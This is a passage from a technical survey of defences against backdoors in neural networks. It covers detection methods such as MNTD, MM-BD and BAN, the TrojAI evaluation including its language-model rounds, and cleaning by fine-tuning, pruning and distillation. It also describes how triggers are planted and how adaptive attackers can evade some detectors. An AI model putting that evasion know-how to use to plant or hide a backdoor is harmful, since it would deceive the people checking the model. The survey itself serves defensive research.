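- Inputs have a fixed size, and each position means the same thing from one input to the next. A mask can then cover any input, and its entries refer to the same place or the same feature every time. Images meet this condition once the user has resized them. If inputs vary in length or have no natural order, the defender first has to decide what the mask applies to.
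- Input values are continuous, so that gradients can guide the search in small steps and the result is still a valid input. Pixels come close enough. For inputs with discrete values, the defender should round the reconstructed trigger to permitted values and measure its ASR again, because a trigger that works only before rounding is of no use to an attacker.
- There is a meaningful notion of "small". Neural Cleanse counts pixels, FeatureRE and BTI-DBF limit the distance between the original and the altered picture, and UNICORN also uses a score of visual similarity. The measure should be low for changes an attacker could make unnoticed and high for changes that really turn one class into another. Running the search on models known to be clean shows how small the reconstructed triggers get without any backdoor.
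- All inputs share one shortcut. For Neural Cleanse it has to be the same pattern in the pixels, and for the others a common set of features is enough. A defender can reconstruct the trigger from half of the clean inputs and test it on the other half, separately for each source class. If it works for only some classes, the search has to run on pairs.

Neural Cleanse's outlier test also needs several classes, most of them without a backdoor, which is a problem for the two-class models common in work on graphs.

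Wang, Yao and colleagues listed whether their method would work beyond images as their first open question about it. They expected the basic idea to carry over, because a target label should be easier to reach than other classes in any type of data. They thought it would be difficult to describe how a trigger enters the input and to measure how vulnerable a class is. Other researchers have since tried the method on speech and speaker models and adapted it to graphs. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) chose it to represent trigger reconstruction in *BackdoorMBTI*, a benchmark that covers images, text and audio.

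## Diagnosing a model without reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction works only if the defender's search can represent the attacker's trigger, and it usually requires clean inputs and gradients. Other diagnostic methods test for effects that a backdoor has on the model whatever form its trigger takes. They suit a defender who doesn't know the trigger's form, has little or no clean data, or can only query the model.

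MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs on a few chosen inputs. MM-BD and BAN measure a property of the suspect model and need no other models for comparison. None of the four methods reconstructs a trigger, so a defender who flags a model this way has no pattern to inspect or use in a repair.

### MNTD: a classifier whose inputs are models

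In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) treat diagnosis as an ordinary classification problem in which each example is a whole model. They call their method Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD).

The defender first trains thousands of "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect model, half of them clean and half backdoored. Shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model, so a small dataset is enough. For each backdoored one, the defender draws a random trigger and adds it to some of the training data:

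$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big)$$

The mask $m$ and pattern $t$ work as in Neural Cleanse, and $\alpha$ sets how transparent the trigger is. A small mask with $\alpha=0$ gives a patch, while a mask over the whole input with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 0.95 gives a faint blend. The target label and the share of poisoned data, from 5% to 50%, also vary at random.

Next, the defender needs a way to turn each model into a list of numbers. MNTD sends the same ten inputs, or queries, to every shadow model and joins the answers into one vector. With ten classes, that makes 100 numbers per model. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, converts this vector into a score. The defender trains the meta-classifier and the queries together:

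$$\min_{\theta,\;X=\{x_1,\dots,x_k\}}\;\sum_i L\big(\text{META}(R_i(X);\theta),\,b_i\big)$$

Here $R_i(X)$ is the vector of outputs from shadow model $i$, $\theta$ denotes the weights of the meta-classifier, and $b_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Backdoored and clean models give similar outputs for most inputs, so random queries do little to distinguish them. Because the defender owns the shadow models, it can compute gradients through them and adjust the queries until the two groups' outputs differ. Leaving the queries random lowered the detection score by as much as 30%.

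To check a suspect model, the defender sends it the ten finished queries and passes the outputs to the meta-classifier. The defender needs the model's confidence in every class, but not its weights.

#### Results by data type

Xu, Wang and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC measures only ranking, so a user still has to choose a threshold for calling a model backdoored. Each figure below is based on 256 backdoored models and 256 clean ones.

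| Task | Size of an inserted trigger | AUC, inserted trigger | AUC, blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (image) | 2×2 to 5×5 pixels | 99.77% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 (image) | 2×2 to 5×5 pixels | 91.95% | 95.45% |
| Ten spoken commands (audio) | 0.05 to 0.2 seconds | 99.90% | 99.83% |
| Electricity use (table) | 1 to 5 hours of readings | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Movie reviews (text) | one or two words | 89.23% | not applicable |

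The defender's dataset was 2% of the size of the full training set, while the attacker's was 50%. For text, the method also needed access to the model's embedding layer, which turns words into continuous numbers, because gradients cannot adjust a query made of separate words.

The speech experiment used enough models to rule out luck, but the conditions were favourable. The shadow models had the same architecture as the models under test, and the triggers in both sets were random noise from the same range. The speech models were small recurrent networks that read a spectrogram and reached 83% accuracy. Xu, Wang and colleagues tried unfamiliar trigger shapes only on images. They also tried a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one, but could not plant it reliably in the speech models. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can separate backdoored speech models from clean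 ones, but not that it would detect a backdoor with an unfamiliar audio trigger or work on a large speech recogniser.

The "table" is also a special case. It consists of half-hourly meter readings, which the network processes as a sequence of weeks to distinguish homes from businesses. Results on it are weak evidence about tables whose columns hold unrelated items such as age and occupation.

#### How far it generalises

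On images, MNTD could still detect backdoors when the trigger shape or the model's architecture was new to it. For five new trigger shapes, including a heart and a watermark, its AUC was 97% to 99.9% on MNIST and 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10. When the suspect model had an architecture that none of the shadow models used, the AUC was 81% to 90% for models trained to tell dogs from cats, though each of these figures comes from only 32 models.

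MNTD did less well in an independent test. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, ran its official code on larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 30 models for each attack. MNTD detected 83% of models with a BadNets patch, but only 30% of those with a single-colour patch and at most 10% of those with a one-pixel change. It also flagged 27% of clean models. The unfamiliar shapes in the original test still had random pixel values, like the triggers in the shadow models. A solid-colour patch looks quite different, which may explain part of the drop. *MM-BD* promotes a competing method, but its results fit the general weakness of learned detectors, which is that they can miss triggers that don't resemble their training examples.

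Training the shadow models is also slow. For MNIST, each of the 4,096 models took about 12 seconds, or about 14 hours in total, after which checking a suspect model took 3 milliseconds. If each shadow model took an hour, training the same number would take 171 days on one graphics processor. A defender can use fewer, and 256 gave good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A service that checks many models for the same task can reuse its shadow models, but someone who has downloaded a single model would have to train them for just one check.

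An adaptive attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can evade MNTD every time by adding the detector's score to the training loss. To counter this, Xu, Wang and colleagues gave the meta-classifier random weights that the attacker cannot know and trained only the queries. Against attackers who trained against a version with their own random weights, the AUC was between 76% and 97%, with 89% and 90% on speech.

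### Universal Litmus Patterns

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) develops much the same idea for image classifiers. It optimises up to ten input images, the litmus patterns, together with a classifier that is simpler than MNTD's. This classifier takes the combined list of a model's logits for those images, which are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities, and outputs the probability that the model has a backdoor. Like MNTD, the method needs only query access to the suspect model, provided that the server returns the logits, and it needs no clean data when testing that model.

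The training objective penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, to favour smooth patterns. Kolouri and colleagues also switch off random neurons in the training models so that the patterns do not depend too much on particular networks.

The experiments used 1,000 to 2,000 trained models per set, some for training the detector and the rest for testing it. Each backdoor used a small hand-drawn patch to make a model classify images from one source class as one target class, and the test models had different patches from the training models. With ten patterns, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 or 0.96 on traffic signs depending on the architecture, and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet. Random noise images did nearly as well on MNIST, at up to 0.94, but never exceeded 0.68 on the other datasets. Checking a traffic-sign model took about 20 milliseconds,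 compared with half an hour for a version of Neural Cleanse that searched every pair of classes.

These patches were new to the detector, but they were still small. Patterns trained on 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on 5×5 triggers, so even a modest change in size mattered. Kolouri and colleagues did not test warps or input-specific triggers. An attacker with full access to the patterns and classifier could bypass this detector too.

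### MM-BD: the largest possible margin

MM-BD needs neither shadow models nor clean data. For each class $c$, it searches all valid inputs for the one on which the model prefers $c$ most strongly:

$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$. The search starts from 30 random inputs and follows gradients, so the defender needs the weights. The input it finds need not resemble the trigger or any real picture.

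Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target label to have an unusually large margin $r_c$. The ordinary features of a class vary from picture to picture, but the trigger has something in common across all poisoned examples, so the model comes to rely on it heavily. They illustrate this with a linear classifier, where $g_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger $v$ to a picture $x$ of class $s$ and labels the result $t$, and the trained model classifies both versions with a margin of at least $\tau$. Then

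$$(w_s-w_t)\cdot x\ge\tau,\qquad (w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau,$$

and adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ge2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the image's evidence for $s$ over $t$ and then put $t$ ahead by the usual margin, so it must favour $t$ over $s$ by at least twice that margin. Real networks aren't linear, so this argument explains the idea but does not guarantee that it holds for them.

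To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is suspicious, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution to the margins of the other classes. If $H_0$ is the cumulative distribution function of that fit and $K$ is the number of classes, the p-value is

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

MM-BD flags the model if $p<0.05$ and names the class with the largest margin as the target label. The exponent corrects for the tendency of the largest of several values to be high by chance. In a ten-class model, a largest margin at the 99th percentile gives $p=1-0.99^9=0.086$, so the model is not flagged, while one at the 99.9th percentile gives 0.009, so it is. Neural Cleanse uses a fixed threshold without this correction.

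Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 against five trigger types, each with one source class and with all possible source classes. It detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class in 77% to 100% of the 30 models per attack, and each scan took 27 seconds. It also flagged 4 of 30 clean models (13%), more than the 5% expected from its threshold. With ten classes, only nine margins remain for fitting the distribution. On CIFAR-100, it flagged none of the 30 clean models and detected 90% to 100% of the backdoored ones.

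MM-BD also detected all ten WaNet models and eight of ten models backdoored with an input-specific attack. For clean-label attacks, detection depended on how well the backdoor worked. MM-BD detected all ten models when the average attack success rate was 94%, but only one of ten when the rate was 11%.

MM-BD fails if every class is a target, as does Neural Cleanse's outlier test. A two-class model would leave only one margin for fitting the distribution. Training data with far more examples of one class can cause false alarms. An adaptive attacker who controls training can also shrink the target's margin while enlarging the others. MM-BD did not flag one such model, which had an ASR of 96%, a clean accuracy of 89% and a p-value of 0.34.

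Wang, Xiang and colleagues also tested MM-BD on audio and point clouds. On speech commands, it classified all ten clean and all ten backdoored models correctly. This is encouraging, but with only ten backdoored models, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%. The test also included only one kind of trigger, which covered 40 of the 8,000 readings in each recording. On point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space, MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. The researchers suggest that even clean point-cloud models may have natural patterns that act like triggers.

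### BAN: adding noise to the neurons

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, disturb the model's weights instead of its inputs. Their method multiplies the weights and bias of each neuron by factors close to 1, and chooses the factors that cause the most errors on clean inputs:

$$\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the noise, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. This noise spreads a clean model's errors over many classes, but in a backdoored model it tends to activate the shortcut, so many clean inputs receive the target label.

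The noise alone gave inconsistent results from run to run, so BAN combines it with BTI-DBF's feature mask, adding a penalty with weight $\lambda_1$ to keep the mask small. BAN then removes the features needed for correct answers and checks what the noisy model predicts from the rest. If the predictions concentrate on one class, BAN classifies the model as backdoored and takes that class as the target. In one test on a small network, the backdoored model assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, compared with 419 for the model without a backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues do not give a numerical threshold, so a user would have to set one, ideally using models known to be clean.

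BAN needs the model's weights and clean data equal to 1% of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-10 tests covering three architectures, five attacks and clean models, it was right 97.22% of the time, compared with 78.61% for UNICORN and 60.56% for Neural Cleanse. It flagged none of the 60 clean models. Its weakest result was 85%, for a blended trigger on one architecture. In smaller tests on Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class part of ImageNet, it detected all the models with WaNet or input-specific backdoors. A CIFAR-10 scan took 56 seconds. The section on how to weigh the reported success on images covers retests of BAN by other researchers.

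The same experiments cast doubt on BTI-DBF, which had identified nearly every target label in its inventors' tests. The original version flagged only 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 with a blended trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty on the mask's size. Without one, the mask can grow until it selects almost every feature, leaving few to search for a backdoor. After they added the penalty, BTI-DBF detected 18 of the BadNets models and all 20 with a blended trigger.

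However, the penalty is sensitive to the value of $\lambda_1$. On CIFAR-10, the mask covered 7,898 of 8,192 units when $\lambda_1$ was 0.7, but only 597 when it was 0.8.

### What would have to change for other data

All four methods have parts that do not refer to pixels, but each also has a component or setting chosen for images.

| Method | Runs unchanged | Needs replacing or retuning |
|---|---|---|
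| MNTD | The meta-classifier and its joint training with the queries, if inputs are continuous and have a fixed size | The random trigger generator and the shadow models; for discrete inputs, also the way queries enter the model |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | The joint training of patterns and classifier, under the same conditions | The training models with patch triggers, and the penalty on neighbouring pixels |
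| MM-BD | The margin, the fitted distribution and the p-value | The range of valid inputs; for discrete inputs, also the gradient search |
| BAN | The weight noise, the feature mask and the check for a dominant class | The noise limit $\epsilon$, which was larger for small images than for large ones, and the penalty $\lambda_1$ |

MM-BD needs the fewest changes for data with continuous values. For categorical data, Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest genetic algorithms as an alternative to its gradient search. BAN never alters the input, which is an advantage for discrete data, but Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it only on images. The hard part of using MNTD is choosing a trigger generator, because the defender has to guess what attackers would do with a new type of data.

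### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested detectors much more broadly than their inventors usually do. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, and its challenge rounds began in 2020 with image classifiers. In each round, teams received some models with known labels, then submitted software to NIST, which ran it offline on hidden models. This prevented the teams from inspecting the test models by hand or adjusting their methods to them.

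People sometimes describe TrojAI as an image benchmark, but its own records show otherwise. The list of datasets in the final report by Reese and colleagues adds up as follows:

| Kind of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Object detection in images | 2 | 918 |
| Text tasks, such as sentiment and question answering | 6 | 6,882 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |
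| Reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 |
| Security tasks, such as malware in PDF files and network traffic | 6 | 2,568 |

Image models make up about 40% of the total. Two of the 27 datasets were for cleaning and the rest for detection. There is no audio or graph category.

The leaderboard scored detectors by AUC and by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. Giving a clean model a 99% chance adds a penalty of 4.6 for that model. NIST warns on the leaderboard that these scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

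The final report's executive summary compares the approaches without giving scores. Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger, although it needed much more computation. Statistics on the weights were fast and worked best on small models, but were much less effective on large, complex ones. Some rounds may also have been easier than real cases, because in later rounds the test team planted backdoors in pretrained models. The weights of these models then changed very little, which helped methods that analyse weights.

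Fewer reference models were also available as models grew larger. The first image round provided 1,000 labelled models for training a detector, while the two detection rounds for large language models provided 12 and 11. Those rounds give a method like MNTD, which learned from 4,096 small models, few examples to learn from. Reese and colleagues conclude that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

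## Cleaning a model by fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and unlearning

A defender who has flagged a model, or who would rather not depend on a diagnosis, can try to remove the backdoor and keep the model. Cleaning methods fall into four families, which overlap in practice:

- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on clean data.
- Pruning switches off neurons that seem to carry the backdoor.
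- Distillation trains the model to imitate the inner activity of a partly cleaned copy of itself.
- Unlearning looks for changes that act like a trigger, and trains the model to give the right answer despite them.

Neural Cleanse's repair is an early example of unlearning.

### Fine-tuning

In plain fine-tuning, the defender trains the model for some more epochs (passes through the data) on clean, correctly labeled examples. The defender uses no information about a trigger, and hopes that the model will lose the backdoor because nothing in the new data reinforces it.

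Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tried this on CIFAR-10 models with ten backdoors, using 2,500 clean images. The attack success rate fell below 2% for patch triggers and the WaNet warp, but stayed at 82% for a blended trigger, 90% for the input-specific SSBA trigger, and 94% for a smooth, low-frequency pattern. In the model with the blended trigger, clean accuracy fell only from 93.44% to 92.48%, so a user who measured only clean accuracy would not have noticed that the backdoor still worked.

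This model already classified clean images well before fine-tuning, which left little for the training to correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the true class's score equals the predicted probability minus 1, so a probability of 0.999 gives a gradient of only −0.001. A neuron that responds only to the trigger may not change at all, because its output on clean images is zero and, with the common ReLU activation, so is the gradient for its weights. Real networks don't fit this case exactly, but Zhu and colleagues found tiny gradients for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. The gradients were no larger for the neurons most affected by the trigger, and most weights had hardly moved after 100 epochs.

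A higher learning rate moves the weights further, which removes more of the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned with 500 clean images against six attacks. At a learning rate of 0.01, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.6% to 12.4% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 90.5%. At 0.02, the ASR fell to 3.0%, but accuracy dropped to 87.0%, because fine-tuning replaced useful features with ones learned from very few images.

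Image augmentation may also explain some of the successes. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Attention Distillation* that random cropping pads training images with black edges, which may resemble a black-and-white patch trigger. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to give the correct label when something like the trigger is present. If so, fine-tuning could be less effective on data types whose usual augmentations do not resemble a trigger.

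#### FT-SAM

Zhu and colleagues propose FT-SAM, which combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation. This general training technique looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. FT-SAM solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal L(w+\epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on clean data, $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, which allows large weights to change more than small ones. For each batch of images, the algorithm computes the gradient $g$ at the current weights and takes the approximate worst change

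$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\lVert T_w\,g\rVert_2}.$$

It then computes a new gradient at $w+\epsilon$ and uses it to update the original weights $w$. Because $T_w$ is squared in the formula for $\epsilon$, a weight four times as large as another with the same gradient gets a perturbation sixteen times as large.

Plain fine-tuning stalls because the loss is already low. FT-SAM measures the gradient at a point where the loss is higher, so the update is larger. It also concentrates on large weights, and in the backdoored models, the neurons with the largest weights tended to respond most to the trigger. FT-SAM noticeably shrank those neurons' weights.

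Across the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR from 95.71% to 2.47%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.81%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10% with FT-SAM, but only because two models with clean-label backdoors started at about 84.5% and gained more than six points from the extra training. With 500 clean images, FT-SAM brought the ASR below 5% for every attack. Plain fine-tuning did not consistently improve with more images. Against the Trojan attack, it left an ASR of 99.70% with 500 images, 35.50% with 2,500 and 99.61% with 5,000.

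The defender must choose $\rho$. Zhu and colleagues used 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, and found that small values may not fully remove complex backdoors. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) retested FT-SAM alongside their own method in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. On traffic signs, a patch backdoor still had an ASR of 100% after FT-SAM, while clean accuracy rose slightly to 95.15%.

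### Pruning

Defenders who prune a model assume that some neurons serve the backdoor and contribute little to ordinary classification. In a convolutional network, they usually remove channels, each of which is the output of one filter over the whole image. Papers often call a channel a neuron too.

#### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced Fine-Pruning in 2018. The defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by their average activity, and removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean images clearly drops. The defender targets these neurons because they may activate only when the trigger is present. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model.

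Zhu and colleagues tested pruning and fine-tuning separately. Pruning alone lowered accuracy by roughly ten percentage points and left the ASR above 97% for seven of eight attacks. Fine-tuning after pruning restored the accuracy and reduced the ASR for the blended trigger to 8.32%, compared with 82.22% for fine-tuning alone. A plausible explanation is that pruning damages the model enough to raise the loss, which makes the gradients larger during fine-tuning. For one clean-label attack, however, the combination did worse than fine-tuning alone, leaving an ASR of 78.72% compared with 10.76%.

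Fine-Pruning depends on a late layer having enough neurons for the backdoor to use different ones from ordinary classification. In the narrow network Li and colleagues used, Fine-Pruning only reduced the average ASR from 99% to 67%. They suspect that the last convolutional layer had so few neurons that the same ones handled both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

#### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

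Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), by Wu and Wang, looks for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights. It uses the weight noise that BAN later adopted for diagnosis. This noise can activate neurons that are dormant on clean images, including backdoor neurons.

ANP assigns each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

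Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the noise, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that noise. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging noise. The outer minimisation lowers the masks of neurons through which the noise does damage, while the first term protects clean accuracy. Wu and Wang set $\alpha=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.4$, ran 2,000 steps and removed every neuron whose mask had fallen below 0.2, without fine-tuning afterwards.

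ANP needs little data because it learns one number per neuron. ResNet-18, the network in the experiments, has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%.

The noise limit, $\epsilon$, has to suit the network. With $\epsilon=0.4$, ANP did not converge on MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, so Wu and Wang halved the limit. A more thorough search for the worst noise can help or hurt, depending on $\epsilon$. Against a blended trigger, increasing the inner search from one step to ten raised the ASR from 0.46% to 31.34% with $\epsilon=0.4$, but lowered it from 65.19% to 0.90% with $\epsilon=0.1$. With $\epsilon=0.4$, clean accuracy was higher after ten steps (94.28%) than after one (93.44%), so a defender who tuned ANP by clean accuracy would have chosen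 the model with the higher ASR.

How well pruning works also depends on the layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer cut the attack success rate to 0.43%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left it at 4.42% and lowered accuracy by several points.

#### Channel Lipschitz Pruning

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes CLP, which needs only the model's weights. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. A trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect, so a channel that detects it should have a high Lipschitz constant.

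The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, it is

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}}\;\le\;\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights, and the spectral norm $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer $i$ can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so CLP compares only the channels' own factors, which are called bounds below. For a convolution, it approximates this factor by the spectral norm of the filter's weights, arranged as a matrix. If $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in one layer, CLP removes every channel whose bound exceeds

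$$\mu+u\,s.$$

Suppose a layer has eight channels with these bounds (the figures are invented):

1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 4.0

The eight channel values add up to 11, so the mean is 1.375. The squared distances from the mean add up to 7.975. CLP divides this sum by the number of channels, which gives a variance of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.998. At $u=2$ the threshold is $1.375+2\times0.998=3.37$, so CLP removes the last channel. At $u=3$ the threshold is 4.37, so CLP removes nothing.

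A larger outlier would not change the result at $u=3$, because it would also raise the standard deviation. Among $n$ values, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.65 for eight channels. CLP therefore can't remove anything at $u=3$ from a layer with fewer than 11 channels, or at $u=5$ from one with fewer than 27. It can also miss outliers in larger layers if there are several, because together they raise the mean and standard deviation. If 7 of 64 channels have the same high bound and the other 57 have the same low one, the high ones lie $\sqrt{57/7}=2.85$ standard deviations above the mean, and CLP keeps them all at $u=3$. Wide image networks rarely come near these limits, but small networks for other data types might. The median-based index from Neural Cleanse does not have this weakness and would give the last channel in the example a score of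 about 20.

CLP also has to take batch normalisation into account. Many convolutional networks follow each convolution with this step, which subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. In a finished model all of these are stored constants, so the two steps amount to a single linear layer with weights

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt v}\,w$$

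where $v$ is the channel's stored variance. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $v$ to avoid dividing by zero.) If the convolution's own bound is 1.0, $\gamma$ is 2 and $v$ is 0.25, the combined bound is $1.0\times2/0.5=4.0$. Looking at the convolution alone would miss this channel, so CLP merges the two steps before it computes the bounds. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes its mean and variance afresh for every input, so there is no constant factor to merge.

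Batch normalisation affects ANP for a different reason. If the noise multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4, the normalisation divides that factor out and the output stays the same. In networks with batch normalisation, ANP therefore applies its noise and masks to the normalisation's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.

CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% on CIFAR-10 with $u=3$, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet with $u=5$, the ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. Cleaning a model took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

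The best value of $u$ depends on the network. Zheng and colleagues found values between 3 and 4 generally reasonable, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on other architectures. A bad setting can ruin the model. When Iwahana and colleagues ran CLP on a CIFAR-10 model with a WaNet backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 93.41% to 10.23% and the ASR was 100%, the scores expected of a model that gives every image the target label. Although CLP needs no data, a user should test the cleaned model on a few labelled images, which would be enough to reveal such a collapse.

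#### Invertible masks

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, add a second mask that does the opposite of the first. Their method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), looks for one mask that removes the backdoor and keeps ordinary classification, and an inverse mask that removes ordinary classification and keeps the backdoor. Apart from a smoothing function, the two masks for each channel are

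$$m=a+s\,(1-a),\qquad \bar m=(1-a)+s\,a.$$

When $s$ is 1, both masks keep the channel, because ordinary classification and the backdoor both use it. When $s$ is 0, exactly one mask keeps it, and $a$ determines which.

The defender first fits the masks on clean images so that the normally masked model's predictions match the full model's and the inversely masked model's predictions differ. The defender then alternates between two steps. The inner step alters each clean image until the full model's prediction changes and the inversely masked model gives the same new prediction. This favours alterations that act through the backdoor. The outer step adjusts the masks until the normally masked model again gives the original predictions for the altered images.

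Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They also report how well cleaning restores the correct answer on triggered images, which the other papers in this section do not. Each cell below gives the median loss of clean accuracy, the median ASR and the median recovery gap, which measures how far the model still is from classifying triggered images correctly. All are ratios multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

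| Method | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2 / 29.5 / 66.5 | 6.2 / 6.0 / 56.1 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 36.7 |
| ANP | 0.0 / 51.4 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 25.2 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 16.7 / 56.9 |
| FT-SAM | 19.0 / 4.6 / 55.3 | 3.6 / 4.8 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 3.3 / 15.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 26.0 / 4.6 / 56.4 | 14.7 / 2.4 / 45.2 | 7.8 / 1.9 / 24.4 |
| IMS | 17.3 / 5.6 / 38.9 | 9.8 / 4.7 / 28.5 | 6.5 / 4.2 / 21.2 |

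With two images per class, IMS, FT-SAM and BTI-DBF all have an ASR near 5, but IMS restores far more correct answers. With 100 per class, FT-SAM does better on all three measures. These figures are medians, and IMS's results varied widely for blended and SSBA triggers, with some failures.

Dunnett and colleagues also tried IMS on a vision transformer trained on traffic signs. They masked embedding dimensions because the network has no convolutional channels to prune. The attack success rate fell below 7% for a patch trigger and to near zero for BppAttack, but stayed between 67% and 73% for an input-specific attack, regardless of how much clean data was used.

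### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), by Li and colleagues, makes both from the same backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean data and freezes it as the teacher. The student starts as an unchanged copy.

NAD compares the two networks by their attention maps, which show where in the image a layer responds most strongly. If $F_i^l$ is the output of channel $i$ in layer $l$, a grid of values over the image, the map is

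$$\mathcal A(F^l)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i^l|^p$$

with $C$ channels and, in the main experiments, $p=2$. The sum runs over channels, so one number remains for each position. Take two positions and two channels, with invented outputs of 1 and 1 at the left position and 3 and 0 at the right. With $p=1$ the map is (2, 3), but with $p=2$ it is (2, 9). Squaring gives more weight to places where a single channel responds strongly, as a channel that detects a trigger might.

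The distillation loss at layer $l$ is the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NAD}}^l=\left\lVert\frac{\mathcal A(F_T^l)}{\lVert\mathcal A(F_T^l)\rVert_2}-\frac{\mathcal A(F_S^l)}{\lVert\mathcal A(F_S^l)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

where $T$ stands for the teacher and $S$ for the student. If the student's map is (2, 9) and the teacher's is (2, 2), the scaled maps are (0.22, 0.98) and (0.71, 0.71), and the loss is 0.56. Training the student then reduces its response on the right relative to the left. The full objective adds these losses to the ordinary classification loss:

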